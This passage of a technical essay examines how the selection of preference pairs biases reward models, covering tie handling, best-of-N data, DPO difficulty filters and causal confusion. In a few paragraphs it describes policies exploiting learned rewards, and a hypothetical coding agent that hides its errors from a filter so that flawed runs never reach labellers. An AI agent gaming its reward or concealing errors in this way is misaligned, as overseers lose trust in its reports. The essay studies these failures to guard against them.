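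A majority vote has a milder effect. It raises 70 per cent to 78 and widens the gap by about half. Keeping all three answers as separate labels avoids the bias at no extra cost, since the project has already paid for them.

Dropping ties is another way of selecting by the answer. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) compared agents on five families of benchmarks and found that about 75 per cent of comparisons were ties when only success counted. Suppose agent A wins 20 per cent of comparisons, B wins 5 per cent and the rest are ties. If a project drops the ties, A wins 80 per cent of the comparisons left and the estimated gap is 1.39. If it splits each tie evenly, as the 2017 team did, A gets 57.5 per cent and the gap is 0.30. Diaz reduced ties to about 35 per cent by also preferring the run that made the same progress sooner. The study evaluated agents and did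 not train a reward model. Its method suits labelling only if people prefer the faster run.

Developers of language models often generate $N$ responses to a prompt, have a person or a model pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. In the simplest version, the rejected response comes from a separate draw. If no single response is common, their formula for the learned reward reduces to

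$$r = (N-1)\,\log F + \text{constant}$$

where $F$ is the share of responses that are worse than this one. The learned gap between a response that beats 90 per cent of the others and one that beats half of them is 0.59 when $N$ is 2, 1.76 when $N$ is 4 and 8.8 when $N$ is 16. The ranking is correct, but the size of the gap depends on $N$ and on what else the model tends to write. It doesn't depend on how much better people think the response is.

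Most projects take the rejected response from the same $N$ responses. The better response then wins every comparison in the data, so a reward model without limits could keep reducing its loss by widening the gaps between rewards. With limits, its gaps approach those of the simpler version as $N$ grows. A larger $N$ also leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when they are plentiful.

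All of these practices preserve the ranking of A over B, but a filter based on the reward model's own predictions can reverse it. Suppose people prefer A 70 per cent of the time, while the current reward model gives A only a 10 per cent chance of being preferred. To remove careless labels, the project discards any answer to which the model gave less than a 20 per cent chance. Only votes for B remain, so the retrained model gives A an even lower chance.

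### Choosing pairs by margin or difficulty

Several recent studies have selected preference pairs for language models after the pairs were labelled, and two of them give opposite advice. Both use DPO, in which a response's implicit reward measures how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was. The margin is the implicit reward of the response people preferred minus that of the one they rejected, so it is negative when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward.

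Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend dropping the hardest pairs:

1. Split the data in half at random, train a reference model on each half, and do this three times.
2. Compute the loss for every pair with the three models that did not train on it, and average the results.
3. Keep the half of the pairs with the lowest loss and train on them from easiest to hardest.

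On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, this raised a Mistral model's win rate from 12.5 to 28.9 per cent and a Llama model's from 15.5 to 25.3 per cent. The baseline figures came from an earlier paper, but the team also got worse results in its own runs with matching settings when it included the hard pairs.

Mislabelling doesn't seem to be the main reason that hard pairs harm training, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40 per cent did not help. Gao and colleagues think that these pairs are too hard for the model to learn. In their tests, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 per cent for one with 14 billion.

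Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping only the tenth of the pairs with the smallest margins, because these change the model most during training. The loss rises as the margin falls, so with the same scoring model these would be the first pairs that Gao and colleagues discard. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on their selection and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better response the higher score:

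| Dataset | Overall: hardest 10% | Overall: random 10% | Overall: all pairs | Reasoning: hardest 10% | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

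Reward models trained on the hardest pairs scored higher overall than those trained on random pairs on all four datasets, but lower on reasoning questions on three of them. On Skywork, most of the drop in reasoning came from using less data, since training on a random tenth of the data lowered the score nearly as much. On RLHFlow, most of the drop came from the selection. A reward model's overall score can therefore rise while it gets worse at one kind of judgement.

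Qi and colleagues found that policies trained using the hardest tenth of the pairs beat those trained using a random tenth in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. They also tested a method they credit to Gao and colleagues, which did no better than random selection on length-adjusted win rate. But Qi and colleagues kept only 10 per cent of the data, and Gao and colleagues had warned against keeping too few easy pairs. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as using reward-model uncertainty, whereas the published version uses the loss.

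The two teams measured difficulty with different models, so a pair that was hard for one may have been easy for the other. The conflict remains unresolved, but *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) suggests that the choice of difficulty may matter little. It selected pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores on a rubric. Raising the minimum gap from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 per cent. However, the study had no run without a filter, and a higher minimum also changed the mix of pairs, including how often the preferred response came from a teacher model.

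The selection rules of Gao and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues both depend on the label. If the labeller had preferred the other response, the same pair would have a different loss and might not be selected. A model's win rate under an AI judge can improve while the model matches the labellers' preferences less well, especially those of labellers whose answers the filter removed. Gao and colleagues concede that their method favours longer responses. Neither rule can save labeller time as it stands, because that requires choosing pairs before anyone has labelled them.

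### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Models often rely on something that accompanies the real cause, an error known as causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin. A reward model can make the same mistake if every good clip in the data shares the same irrelevant feature.

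Tien and colleagues tested how much damage this does. They recorded 324 runs of a competent simulated robot with varying amounts of random movement added, and a program used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a reward model to these labels, checked it on pairs from separate runs and used it to train a policy.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
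|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's face from the front. Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative behind it. A correct reward would include $-|x|$, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like $-x$. The two are equal in front of the mouth, so the reward model could pass almost any test on the recorded runs. Two units behind the mouth, the correct value is −2 and the learned one is +2, so the policy pushed the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

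The recorded runs contained very few clips from behind the head, although nobody had deliberately excluded them. A rule that selects only from such a pool cannot make up for the shortage.

One of the simulated labellers skipped any pair in which both runs were poor. The resulting reward model predicted new labels at least as well as one trained on labels from an error-free labeller who judged every pair, but the policy trained on it was far worse. Skipping pairs didn't cause this harm on the four-legged robot in *B-Pref*, possibly because labelling there continued as the policy changed.

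More data raised success at feeding from 6 per cent with 780 labels to 60 per cent with 52,326, but hardly helped with scratching. Penalising the policy for leaving the range of the recorded runs made the results worse. Tien and colleagues also tried 50 rounds of labelling new runs and retraining, but the policies still did badly.

This last result conflicts with the Atari studies, where continued labelling ended such exploits. Tien and colleagues call their test preliminary. They added each round's comparisons to the old data and continued training the same reward model, so the old data may have outweighed the new. Even so, continued labelling evidently does not always end such exploits.

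### What dramatic moments leave out

A reward model scores every step of a run, including the kinds of step that labellers never see. Suppose a coding run has 200 steps and labellers see only the three most decisive. The right choice at a decisive step earns 3 points. The reward model also happens to give 0.05 points for each status message, and no label corrects this. Sixty messages then earn as much as the right choice, and the policy can send them without solving anything.

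A rule that shows labellers only decisive steps will hardly ever pick a status message, so labelling can continue for months without correcting the error. If the project drew clips from the whole run, labellers would soon see the pointless messages.

The needless detours that drained a delivery robot's battery would also be hard to learn from short clips. Suppose one detour lowers the chance that a labeller prefers a clip from 50 per cent to 48. A project would need about 2,400 answers to distinguish that from indifference with 95 per cent confidence. If the effects of 30 such detours add up, labellers will prefer a run without them 92 per cent of the time, and a handful of comparisons between whole runs will reveal the problem.

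Filters also miss failures that leave no sign, such as rebooting without consent, and an agent can learn to produce more of them. Suppose a filter sends every run with an error message to labellers, who mark the errors down. A coding agent can avoid the low reward by writing correct code or, often more easily, by hiding its errors. Runs with hidden errors never reach a labeller, so the reward model isn't trained to score them below correct ones.

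Tien and colleagues did not select moments by importance, so their results support these worries only indirectly.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest precaution is to choose some of the queries at random. If 100 of 1,000 labels go to random queries, and each is half as informative as a label on a selected query, the project loses the equivalent of 50 selected labels, or 5 per cent of the total. The real loss may be close to zero, since selection often does little better than chance. A sample of 100 random moments has a 95 per cent chance of including a fault that affects 3 per cent of moments, but only a 10 per cent chance of including one that affects 0.1 per cent. The random moments should come from recent runs.

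Recording the probability of selecting each query, as *Harness-Bench* did for whole runs, takes no labels. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights for selecting from a pool without repeats. For the $m$-th of $M$ queries from a pool of $N$, chosen with probability $q_m$, the weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

When 100 queries are chosen from a pool of 1,000, the first query chosen has a weight of 1 if the choice was random. Its weight is 0.28 if the rule made it five times as likely to be chosen as under random choice, and 4.6 if the rule made it one-fifth as likely.

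The weights remove the bias completely only if every item in the pool had some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the top-ranked pair fails this condition. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, but the weights are then very uneven. If 10 of the 100 queries are random, each of those gets a weight of about 9.5 and each of the others about 0.05. The effective sample size is 11, so the correction discards most of what the selected labels could contribute. It discards much less if the rule turns its scores into moderate probabilities instead of always taking the top-ranked pair.

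Effective sample size can overstate how much weighting reduces precision, because it doesn't measure how well the rule chooses items. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate would be exact if the rule selected items in proportion to their loss. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but a rule based on rough predictions of them can make the weighted estimate more precise than the unweighted one.

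Removing the bias doesn't always improve training. In the team's tests, the weights that remove it helped a simple linear model but made neural networks that classify images slightly worse or no better. Networks tend to fit their training data too closely, which makes their error look smaller than it is. Selecting unusually hard items makes the error look larger, so without the weights the two biases partly cancelled out. These were small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and a large reward model may behave differently. For now, the weights are safer for evaluating a reward model than for training it.

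A reward model's accuracy is also easier to measure with a randomly drawn test set, which needs no weights. If the accuracy is around 80 per cent, about 250 random pairs will estimate it to within 5 percentage points, and about 60 will estimate it to within 10. The 250 pairs would cost $1,375 at $5.50 for a chosen moment, or $18,250 at $73 for an expert reading. A test set of actively selected pairs would make the reward model look worse than it is, because those pairs are harder than average.

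A random test set from the original pool would not have caught the failures that Tien and colleagues found, since their reward models did very well on such pairs. The test pairs have to include behaviour from the newly trained policy. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the policy trained on it 277 points and the good policy 124, while their true scores were −27 and 129. A labeller who compared a few runs of the two policies would have seen at once that the good policy was better. Twenty comparisons at $73 each cost $1,460, which is little to pay before relying on a new policy.

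Projects can also balance the pairs by length and style, so that the reward model can't succeed by preferring long or neatly formatted runs. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark of agent runs. They spread pairs across different lengths and different amounts of text from tools, and made some of the worse runs by lightly editing good ones. They also balanced near misses with pairs that differ clearly. Balancing takes no extra labels, but the team had to generate and score many candidate runs. It also spreads a project's labels thinly if every band needs enough pairs. For example, 1,000 pairs split over four bands of length and three of style leave about 83 for each combination.

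Wang and colleagues also selected the benchmark's pairs by the answers they received. They discarded cases that remained ambiguous and kept a pair only if a second round of AI judging confirmed the preference. Two people who checked 291 pairs agreed well, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the task type, but they would probably have agreed less on the discarded cases.

Projects should balance the lengths of runs when choosing pairs, before anyone compares them. If the longer run wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons and a project deletes 400 of those wins to even out the score, it loses 40 per cent of its labels and erases any real preference for thorough work. Pairing runs of similar length avoids both problems, but the project still needs some pairs that differ in length to teach the reward model when extra detail is worth reading.
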